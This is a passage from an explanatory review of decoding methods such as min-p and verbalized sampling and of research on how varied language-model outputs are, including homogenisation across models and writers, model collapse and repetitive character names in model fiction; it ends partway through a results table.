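- **Min-p**, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Turning Up the Heat*, multiplies the highest probability by a base value such as 0.1. It drops every token whose probability is below the result, rescales and draws.

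In the table, p is 0.9, the base value is 0.1, and the temperature takes effect first.

| Next word | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.5 | T = 1, top-p or min-p | T = 1.5, top-p | T = 1.5, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 40% | 61% | 14% | 43% | 16% | 35% |
| woman | 25% | 24% | 10% | 27% | 11% | 25% |
| dog | 16% | 10% | 8% | 17% | 8% | 19% |
| stranger | 11% | 5% | 6% | 12% | 7% | 15% |
| heron | 3% | 0.3% | 2% | 0 | 3% | 6% |
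| 5,000 unsuitable tokens | 5% | 0.0002% | 60% | 0 | 55% | 0 |

A low temperature almost eliminates the errors, but it also makes the heron ten times rarer. At temperature 1, top-p and min-p remove both the errors and the heron. Raising the temperature to 1.5 makes the suitable words more equally likely but gives 60% of the probability to unsuitable ones. Top-p barely helps at this temperature, because it has to keep more than 4,000 unsuitable tokens to reach 90% of the probability. Min-p removes all the unsuitable tokens and keeps the heron.

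Min-p can do this because a higher temperature also lowers its cutoff. It keeps a token if the token's original probability is at least base^T times that of the most likely token. With a base of 0.1, the cutoff falls from 10% of the top token's probability at T = 1 to about 3% at T = 1.5. A user could keep the same five words at temperature 1 by setting the base to 0.03, or by using top-p with p = 0.94. Whether min-p looks better than top-p therefore depends partly on how carefully someone has tuned each.

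*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) explains why cutting off improbable tokens works. Because of how a language model computes its output, it can't represent every distribution over its vocabulary exactly, and it may give some probability to tokens that could never occur. The paper proves that dropping tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a true probability above zero. The remaining tokens can still include bad choices, and the threshold may also remove good ones.

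### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. At temperature 1.5, Mistral 7B solved 18.4% of the GSM8K mathematics problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. But top-p had the best GSM8K score in the comparison, 36.1% at temperature 0.7, where min-p scored 35.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, min-p scored 26.3% at temperature 2 and top-p scored 6.5%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The result suggests that min-p kept the answers readable at that temperature, but it is weak evidence that the model still reasoned well.

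In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) found that Nguyen and colleagues had left out a third of the human ratings, those for sampling with temperature alone. Schaeffer and colleagues made 12 comparisons between min-p and the two alternatives, covering quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of them. After a correction for running many tests, it was significantly better in only one, for quality at temperature 3 against sampling with temperature alone.

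Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new human study, in which min-p was ahead only at settings where it scored lower than it did at more ordinary ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models on GSM8K, in both base and post-trained versions. They used 31 temperatures and up to six settings per sampler. When every sampler had the same number of settings to choose from, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the rest. With a different prompt format, min-p scored higher for 2 of 12 models. In the original paper's tests with AI judges, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as temperature alone.

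Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at a fixed temperature because users often choose one and keep it. Min-p is probably the safer choice for users who insist on a high temperature, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly suggest a benefit there. The evidence doesn't show that min-p produces better text for users who can tune all the settings.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

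Decoding algorithms work with whatever probabilities the prompt produces, but a different prompt changes the probabilities themselves. Zhang and colleagues, who measured typicality bias in human preferences, use this in verbalized sampling. For a joke about coffee, it works as follows:

1. The user asks for five jokes together with their probabilities.
2. The model writes five jokes and a number beside each. In one example, the numbers were 0.18, 0.12, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07.
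3. A program or the user draws one joke according to the numbers. They add up to 0.62, so the first joke has a 29% chance and the last an 11% chance.
4. If more jokes are needed, the user repeats the request. Asking for too many at once lowers their quality.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) spells out the step of drawing from the list of answers, which is easy to overlook because people often keep the whole list. Users can also get more unusual answers by asking for ones with probabilities below a limit, such as 0.1.

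In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked five times for a single joke gave the same one, about a coffee getting mugged, each time. They argue that post-training pushes a model towards the most typical response to each kind of request. By their account, the most typical response to a request for a single joke is one particular joke, while the most typical response to a request for a set of jokes with probabilities is a varied set that resembles the distribution learned in pretraining.

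In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly and improved human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, and more capable models tended to benefit more.

Other experiments suggest that much of the benefit comes from writing several answers in one response. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked GPT-4o for random draws from simple distributions, either singly or in lists, and measured how much probability would have to move to match the target. For a fair coin, the figure was 0.45 with single draws, so about 95% of them landed on the same side, and 0.00 with lists of two. For a random whole number from 1 to 5, it fell from 0.60 with single draws to 0.00 with lists of five.

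The forty lists of two coin tosses contained equal numbers of heads and tails overall, which would happen only about 9% of the time with 80 independent tosses. The model seems to have balanced each list by conditioning the second toss on the first. This is useful for variety, but it means the answers in a list are not independent samples.

Asking a model to state probabilities can also replace many separate requests. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) studied choices among 300 airports. Hundreds of requests for a single destination gave degenerate distributions, while one request for a distribution gave a much richer one. At temperature 1, the five most likely airports in that distribution had 46% of the probability. The richer distribution may not accurately reflect where people want to travel.

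### Lists without probabilities

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested whether the probabilities are needed at all. They compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that simply asks the model to list every answer it can think of. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of all distinct answers and divides the total by the highest possible one. For 200 answers to each of a set of open-ended questions, the results were:

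| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List, asked for in the user's request | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| The same with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| List, asked for in standing instructions | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| The same with probabilities | 25.5% | 17.5% |

Verbalized sampling did slightly better than plain listing when the request for several answers was in the standing instructions, as in its original form, but worse when the request was in the user's message. Listing in the user's message did best for GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues conclude that verbalized sampling performs about the same as listing, if not worse. Their measure scores the whole set of answers, so the stated probabilities could affect the score only by changing what the model wrote. The comparison doesn't test whether sampling answers according to those probabilities gives a realistic distribution.

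Asking for a list of answers also lowers their quality. For a model chosen at random from the 18 tested, moving from single requests to lists raised the number of distinct answers out of 50 from 13.7 to 27.8, but lowered average quality from 4.9 to 3.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. Answers also got worse further down the list, and on another set of questions, answers in lists were only about a third as long as those requested singly. A list prompt may therefore suit titles better than complete stories.

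### Calibration as the limit on diversity

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute the limits of decoding to the model's probabilities. A model has good order calibration if it ranks every valid next token above every invalid one, and good shape calibration if it gives each token a probability proportional to the number of valid texts that begin with it. Both differ from calibration in the sense of agreement between confidence and correctness.

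One of their examples shows poor order calibration. Qwen3.5-35B had begun a very short story with "In", and the researchers forced different tokens to come next. They let the model finish each story and had an AI judge score it out of 10:

| Rank of the token | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "In 2045" | 10 |
| 208 | "Ineeded" | 7 |
| 507 | "Inebriated" | 10 |
| 508 | "In" followed by a Chinese word | 5 |
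| 35,007 | "In Darth Vader's castle" | 10 |

Top-p, min-p and top-k, which keeps the k most likely tokens, all discard the tokens ranked below a cutoff. Any cutoff low enough to keep Darth Vader also keeps the faulty tokens ranked above it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved that the losses multiply if the same conflict occurs at many steps. For example, if avoiding errors means giving up 10% of the valid continuations at each of 50 steps, only about 0.5% of the valid texts remain reachable.

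Poor shape limits diversity even when the order is perfect. Suppose two tokens are valid at each step, with probabilities of 90% and 9%, and the invalid tokens share the remaining 1%. After ten steps, the text is valid 90% of the time, but the effective number of valid texts, calculated from the entropy, is only 2% of the 1,024 possible. Raising the temperature would make the two valid tokens more equally likely but would also produce more invalid text.

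To estimate how much filtering could improve, the researchers used the judge's labels to keep only valid tokens in the first two steps of a response. They compared this with ordinary samplers, each at its best setting that kept at least 80% of the output valid. Average diversity of meaning was 0.40 with the labels, 0.33 with top-k, 0.29 with min-p, and 0.25 with top-p or no filter. Top-k scored higher than min-p despite being older and simpler, but results varied too much to rank the samplers firmly.

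The problem appeared across 14 models, and larger ones were only slightly better at ranking valid tokens first. It also depends on the task. When Llama 3.1 8B named a random US state, the valid tokens ranked first, and a cutoff set to the number of valid tokens achieved perfect validity and diversity. The evidence for stories is less direct. The judge agreed with human labels about 81% of the time, and the researchers explored only three consecutive tokens, so the loss over a whole story is an extrapolation.

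A sampling rule that uses only probabilities cannot distinguish a rare good word from a rare bad one. Recovering the good ones requires another source of judgement, such as a person or model choosing among several drafts. Prompting can do more because it changes how the model ranks possible words, but it depends on abilities the model still has, and one-sided training like that in Dierking and colleagues' experiments can weaken those abilities. Verbalized sampling also left about a third of the base model's diversity unrecovered, although some of that third may have been errors.

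### Training a model to vary its answers

Some newer methods change the model so that sampling works better. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to draw from the distributions they state. On kinds of distribution not used in training, the draws came closer to the target when the prompts listed the possible outcomes. With the list removed from these prompts, 77% of the improvement remained. But in an earlier prompt format without the list, training barely helped, and the share of valid outputs fell from 64% to 40%.

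In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make variety controllable for longer texts. They collect answers to each prompt from several teacher models and select a set that covers as many different kinds as possible. During fine-tuning, they add random noise to the numbers that represent a few special tokens in the prompt, and the model learns to use the noise to choose among the answers. New noise at generation time then leads to a different answer.

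They fine-tuned two small models on 10,000 prompts and tested them with 30 stories for each of 100 new prompts. Variety is the average difference in meaning between stories, and two AI judges scored quality. Both scales run from 0 to 100:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: variety | Quality | Llama 3.1 8B: variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 30.2 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 36.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 | 29.6 | 41.7 |
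| Verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 | 40.7 | 40.4 |
| Varied data, no noise | 40.1 | 41.8 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 48.8 |

PRISM scored about one point lower than verbalized sampling on variety and more than eight points higher on quality. Most of its variety came from the training data, since training on the varied answers alone increased variety almost as much. The noise mainly improved quality. Turning off the noise in the trained Qwen model lowered quality to 45.4 and variety to 37.7.

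The noise has no labels, so a user can use it to get a different story but not to request a sadder one, for example. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so users of a closed chatbot can't add it themselves.

### Weighing variety against quality

How good a method looks depends on how researchers combine the two goals. Liu and colleagues add up quality over distinct answers, which can favour many mediocre answers over fewer good ones. On everyday requests from real users, with 50 answers to each, OLMo 2 1B had a higher diversity coverage than GPT-5.4:

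| Model | Distinct answers | Average quality | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0 | 4.7 | 21.1% |

Banayeeanzade and colleagues instead set a minimum share of valid output and look for the most varied output that meets it. This prevents a large number of bad answers from scoring highest, but it treats every answer above the minimum as equally good. Another measure, which Liu and colleagues chose not to use, gives less weight to later answers because users lose patience.

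These measures suit different uses. Someone brainstorming titles can ignore forty weak ones if the list contains a great one, so the best few answers matter more than the average. Variety adds little when the user will take the first answer, and Liu and colleagues suggest asking for a single answer in that case.

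## How similar the texts of different models and their users become

If a model gives everyone who asks for a story the same few stories, its users' writing can become more alike. Such homogenisation can also occur between the outputs of different models. Researchers have found signs of both, but the apparent size of the effect depends on how they measure similarity and what they compare it with.

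### Measures of similarity

The simplest measures compare wording. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and a common score divides the number of different n-grams in a set of texts by the total number. A score near 1 means few sequences recur. Such scores are easy to compute but don't always reflect meaning. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" share three of their four words but make different comparisons. "The hours flow past like a stream" repeats the river comparison in other words.

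Other measures use embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Treated as vectors, the embeddings of related texts point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Values in between are hard to interpret because a shared topic, length or tone also raises the score. For example, if two answers to the same prompt scored 0.85 when they expressed the same idea and 0.70 when they didn't (invented numbers), the average for a set of answers would range only from 0.70, if no two shared an idea, to 0.85, if they all did.

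Another approach sorts the texts into kinds and calculates the effective number of kinds from their shares p:

exp(−Σ p log p)

Three equally common kinds give an effective number of 3. One kind with a share of 80% and twenty others with 1% each also give 3.0, so interpreting the figure also requires the share of the most common kind.

In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025) add a measure of grammatical variety, which represents each sentence as a tree of grammatical relations and compares the trees. They warn that gibberish can score well on variety, so the measures make sense only for text of reasonable quality.

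Any measure of similarity needs a baseline, because some prompts lead most people to the same answer. For example, most people asked to complete "as busy as a" would write "bee", which isn't a sign of declining creativity. The best baseline is answers from people given the same prompts, but several well-known studies don't include this comparison.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests, which have many good answers, and described 25 of the models in detail. They took 100 prompts from Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 such requests that real users had sent to chatbots. Each model answered each prompt 50 times at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

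The researchers first measured how much each model repeated itself. In 79% of model-prompt combinations, the average cosine similarity between answers was above 0.8. For comparison, answers to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

The average similarity between the answers of two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave identical mottos for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

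In another test, the researchers pooled the 1,250 answers to each prompt and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, these 50 came from about eight different models, whereas they might all have come from one if every model had its own style and ideas.

The study's best-known example is the prompt to write a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the answers of 25 models appeared to form two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Jiang and colleagues could not determine why the models agree. They suggest companies may use overlapping data or train on text from one another's models. Fortier and colleagues found that base models also converge on the same kind of prompt, which may contribute to the agreement.

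### What survives the reanalysis

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues checked these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They obtained the original answers of 43 of the models and collected 9,000 new metaphors on 12 topics from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The time metaphors consist of one dominant image and many less common ones, rather than two clusters. Claude Fable 5 read 750 new answers and noted what each compared time to. "River" appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and 33 other images appeared less often. The shares total more than 100% because some answers listed several metaphors to choose from. In the original models' answers, "river" appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

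This corrects the description of the answers but does not make them look more varied. Of the 617 new answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used "river", and the effective number of images was 1.9. The rare images came largely from five models that listed several options. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so these figures overstate how similar the models' answers usually are.

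The more serious problem is that the baseline consists of answers to different prompts. These share neither topic nor format, so any two sensible answers to the same prompt will look similar by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. They identified these pairs in two ways, by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas and by grouping the embeddings automatically.

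| Pairs of answers | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs, from *Artificial Hivemind* | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from the original study's test of min-p sampling. The study's figures for ordinary sampling were at least as high. A pair that scores above 0.8 can consist of a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, but pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

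The table allows a rough estimate of how much repetition remains. Suppose that every pair with the same idea scores above 0.8, and so do 20% of the pairs with different ideas. For 61% of all pairs to score above 0.8, about half of them must share an idea. If 32% of the pairs with different ideas score above 0.8, that share falls to 43%. If some pairs with the same idea score below 0.8, the true share is higher. The estimate combines somewhat different sets of models and prompts, but it suggests that the repetition is substantial even though the original baseline exaggerated it.

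The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is harder to interpret. If the models were indistinguishable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is between that and complete separation, but nobody has measured what the count would be for 25 truly different writers.

Newer models still give similar answers when given the same prompt repeatedly. In the reanalysis of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average similarity between one model's answers was 0.805, about the same as in the original study.

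The two teams also disagree about remedies. Jiang and colleagues concluded from the failure of min-p that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p was never shown to increase variety, so its failure is little evidence about other methods that need no retraining. They tried five rewordings of the prompt, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling images. The strongest rewordings reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 34% of classifiable answers, but the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, so there is little evidence that the rewordings produced many new ideas.

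Neither paper compares the models with people, who may also favour the river, a common metaphor for time since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Comparisons with human answers

In *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), eight of the researchers each answered 100 prompts that have many acceptable answers. Asked to name a dappled-gray filly, they suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. Five answers from GPT-4o were Silver Mist, Silvermist, Silvermist, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, the researchers gave eight different answers, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times.

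To score the models, the researchers counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names didn't count. They labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small model to apply it, which agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs. They then drew ten answers to each prompt from 20 models released up to early 2025:

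| Model | Different answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.3 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.7 |

Smaller models usually gave more varied answers, but the smallest Llama model did worse than the versions with 3, 8 and 405 billion parameters on a score that counted both variety and quality.

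The eight people all worked or studied at the same university, so a broader group would probably have given even more varied answers. The comparison also depends on whether a model should stand for one person or a group. One person asked five times about the best car would probably repeat the same choice, whereas five people would name several. Comparing a model with a group makes sense because millions of people consult the same model, but someone who wants reliable advice may prefer a consistent answer.

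The models could also give more varied answers than they normally did. When the researchers kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro were roughly as varied as the people. Rephrasing the prompt or telling the model to give unique answers barely increased variety.

Other comparisons also found less variety in models' texts than in people's. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which a human essay added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay did. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes work by Wenger and Kenett, who gave people and models standard creativity tests. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even after adjusting for differences in how the answers were structured.

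*Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025) compared text from post-trained models with existing human text. The models continued Wikipedia articles from the first 256 words and news stories from the first 180, and answered questions from an online forum. For Llama models, the paper compared five measures of readability and sentence structure on each of the three sources. The model text varied less than the human text in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and very complex sentences were often rarer. The model text stayed closer to a typical level of difficulty but was not consistently easier, since the averages rose in some cases and fell in others.

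### Claims about the world

Models may also narrow the range of facts and opinions that people encounter. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested 27 models on 155 topics, including democracy, K-pop, and people and events from 12 countries. They used 200 requests for each topic, such as a request for an essay. Another model broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims with the same meaning. The researchers calculated the effective number of different claims for each topic.

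Because the samples were incomplete, the researchers reduced each one to the same coverage before comparing sources. If 30 of 100 claims appear only once, roughly 30% of further claims would probably be new, so the sample covers about 70% of what the source might produce. The same number of claims from a more repetitive source would cover more.

The output of GPT-5, the best model, contained an average of 2,621 effectively different claims per topic. The top 40 pages of a Google search for the topic contained 3,110, or 18.7% more. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers could not always reduce the search sample when its coverage was already very low.

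Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen. This is compatible with the lack of progress in the time metaphors, since a model can make more varied claims about the Berlin Wall and still compare time to a river. Giving the models passages from search results also made their claims more varied, raising the average from about 940 to 1,600. The increase was smaller for countries with less varied search results. On topics tied to a particular country, the models tended to repeat claims from English Wikipedia more than those from the local-language version.

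Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and therefore give more uniform answers. Because their measure does not check whether claims are true, some of the small models' variety may be mistakes. The search results may also contain errors, so it is uncertain how well 18.7% reflects the amount of useful information a reader loses.

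### Stories and essays written with AI

Similar model output doesn't necessarily make people's writing similar, because writers can reject or rework it. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this with 293 people who wrote eight-sentence stories for young readers. One group wrote without AI, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had used AI.

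| Compared with writers working alone | One idea available | Five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

"Usefulness" here means how well the story suited its readers and how likely it was to become a publishable book. The writers who had done worst on a separate creativity test gained most. With five ideas available, their stories scored up to 26.6% higher for writing quality, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

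The increase in similarity is statistically clear, but its size is harder to judge. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average of the others in its group. Stories by people working alone already scored about 90 out of 100 and covered a range of 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Stories written with GPT-4's ideas were also closer to those ideas, which suggests that the ideas anchored the writers. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the stories become less varied collectively.

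Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, examined whether the type of model matters. They hired 38 experienced writers, who wrote 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. Each writer worked without a model, with the base model GPT-3, and with a version of InstructGPT trained on human feedback. When using a model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore. They accepted one about 70% of the time, and each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

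The researchers summarised each essay as a list of key points and measured how much the lists for the same topic overlapped in wording. They also counted repeated phrases and key points across all the essays:

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of key points between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Five-word sequences that repeat an earlier one | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
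| Key points that repeat an earlier one | 5.9% | 7.3% | 12.3% |

The last row depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but InstructGPT had the most repetition at every threshold tried. The differences between writing alone and writing with GPT-3 were not statistically significant. Writers relied on the two models to about the same extent, so the amount of help does not explain the difference between InstructGPT and GPT-3. The sentences people wrote themselves remained as varied as before. The extra similarity came mainly from InstructGPT's suggestions, which fits the evidence that post-training reduces variety. Both models are old, and the experiment does not show how much similarity today's assistants would add.

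### Replications and longer use

A later experiment suggests that more varied AI ideas can prevent this increase in similarity. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's design, but with ideas from AI personas designed to differ from one another. Similarity fell by 0.49 with one idea and by 0.36 with five, though neither change was statistically significant. The sample was only 97 stories, but the 95% confidence intervals for the changes (about −1.4 to 0.4 and −1.3 to 0.6) exclude the increases that Doshi and Hauser found. The two experiments had different participants, so the personas may not account for the whole difference in results.

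*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (July 2026), a preregistered study of metaphors, found that the loss of variety came mostly from using AI to generate ideas. Groups of people with diverse language backgrounds kept their advantage in variety when they came up with the ideas themselves and used AI for other steps. The result agrees with Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which GPT-4 supplied the starting ideas. It also suggests that a writer who asks for help with phrasing may lose less variety than one who asks for a plot.

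*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most such experiments treat AI as an assistant to a human writer. The effect on variety may differ when AI does most of the work and a person contributes at one stage.

There is little evidence about longer use. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) had people, AI models or a mixture of both develop stories over many rounds. The AI-only network's stories were the most varied in the first five rounds but became less varied over time, and the mixed network's stories were the most varied by the end. An experiment with a single round would therefore have ranked the groups differently. However, the study measured variety by comparing the words in the stories, and post-training can make a model's wording more varied while its ideas become less varied.

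Studies of published writing cover longer periods than experiments do, but can't isolate the effect of AI as an experiment can. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that writing became more uniform and less complex while its core content stayed the same. Writing can therefore lose stylistic variety even where people keep their own ideas. It is not yet known whether months of using an assistant also change how people write without it.

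### Training on model output

Text written with AI can end up in the training data of later models, and each generation may then repeat and amplify the previous one's loss of variety. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each model learns from the output of the one before, the output can lose rare content first and eventually bear little resemblance to the original human text. Guo and colleagues describe similar experiments in which the variety of words, grammar and meaning fell with each generation, especially in creative tasks.

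Chance alone can cause this loss of variety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model learns from 100 human stories and then writes 100 of its own. The chance that a new story is of a given kind equals that kind's share of the human stories. Each later model learns only from the stories of the model before it. A kind that appears once among the human stories has a 37% chance of being missing from the first model's stories, and once it's missing, no later model can bring it back.

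Variety can be measured here as the chance that two stories drawn at random are of different kinds. With n stories per generation, each round multiplies the expected value by

1 − 1/n

The result changes if the developer keeps all the earlier stories and adds the new ones to them. Each new batch is then a smaller part of the whole, and the proportion of variety lost in round t falls to

1 / (n × (t + 1)²)

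These losses shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than about 0.645/n. For n = 100, the expected variety compared with the human stories is:

| Rounds | Each set replaces the last | Each set joins the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.4% |

The reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), mainly argues that collapse results from discarding the human data and does not occur when human and synthetic text accumulate together. In the example, human stories make up only 1% of the data after 100 rounds, yet almost all the variety remains.

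The example covers only random losses, which would happen much more slowly in real training sets because they are so large. Post-trained models also have systematic preferences for certain kinds of text. If every model wrote too many stories of the most common kind, the accumulated data could still drift towards that kind as the human share shrank. Keeping human writing at a fixed share would limit this drift. With a share of 20%, a kind that makes up 1% of human stories would always make up at least 0.2% of the training data.

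To maintain such a share, developers need to know which new text people wrote, which can be hard, as the suspicious answers in Schaeffer and colleagues' pilot show. Wright and colleagues found that a model's claims are more varied when it is given passages from a web search, but they warn that this benefit could disappear if language models eventually write most web pages.

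## Fiction and stylised writing

No test settles which of two stories is better, so training does little to correct a model's overuse of certain names, phrases and plots. This repetition is hard to notice in a single story but becomes obvious across many. Readers also disagree about quality, and trained writers and the general public often prefer different texts.

### What writers object to

*Fabula* (2026), which describes a storytelling tool developed with writers, lists repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable, moralising endings as common complaints about model fiction. Some of the evidence comes from experiments led by Tuhin Chakrabarty. In an early one, expert writers rated stories by professionals and by models on a version of the Torrance test, a standard measure of creativity, and found the models' stories less creative. Models from late 2023 could not reliably apply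 such tests themselves.

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) turned paragraphs of published fiction and creative non-fiction into writing instructions and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Eighteen professional writers then made 8,035 edits to 1,057 of the resulting paragraphs, about 7.6 per paragraph. The edits fell into seven categories, including clichés, purple prose, poor sentence structure and unnecessary exposition. None of the three models wrote better than the others.

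One instruction asked for a narrator's account of a meal with her father at a Japanese restaurant. The model described a room "where the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks" and a chef whose nod acknowledged "our consistency without words". The sounds could belong to any Japanese restaurant, and the model explains what the nod means. The edited version instead says that this is a father-daughter dinner and that the two have been coming for two years, since the mother died.

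Expert readers generally preferred paragraphs edited by writers to those edited by a model, and preferred both to the unedited text. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that edits also make better training data than ordinary comparisons, in which a judge chooses between two answers. If both answers contain the same clichés, the model learns nothing about clichés from the judge's choice, whereas an edited paragraph paired with its original shows exactly what to change.

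### Character names

Critics often call the recurring features of model prose "slop". *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) uses Paech and colleagues' definition of slop as wording that appears orders of magnitude more often in model output than in human text. It distinguishes four kinds: character names such as Elara, sensory clichés such as "a shimmer of light", intensifiers such as "profoundly", and formulas such as "It's not X, it's Y".

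Names are the easiest of these to count. In November 2026, Mozo Quesada and colleagues reported on 44,782 stories by 20 models, in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five things in a fixed order, and the model received these things as pictures or words. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so the figures may not apply to the leading models.

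On average, a model gave its favourite name to more than a fifth of its named characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. To measure the repetition, the researchers calculated the chance that two characters drawn at random share a name. If name i appears cᵢ times among N characters, this chance is

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

For example, if four of ten characters are called Elara, two are called Elias and the other four each have a unique name, the result is 14/90, or 16%. The models' average was 7.3%, about what they would get by choosing at random from 14 names.

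The researchers compared several remedies that need no access to the model's weights:

- A ban gives the model a list of its 20 most frequent names and tells it not to use them.
- A reviewer model checks each story's names against a running count and asks for a revision if one appears too often.
- Speculative naming has the model write the story with placeholders, then propose five sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling. In the strict version, a program chooses the most probable set in which every name has a share below 2%, both in the model's earlier stories and in the current run.

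| Method | Chance of sharing an old favourite | Chance of sharing a new name | English names found in US records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
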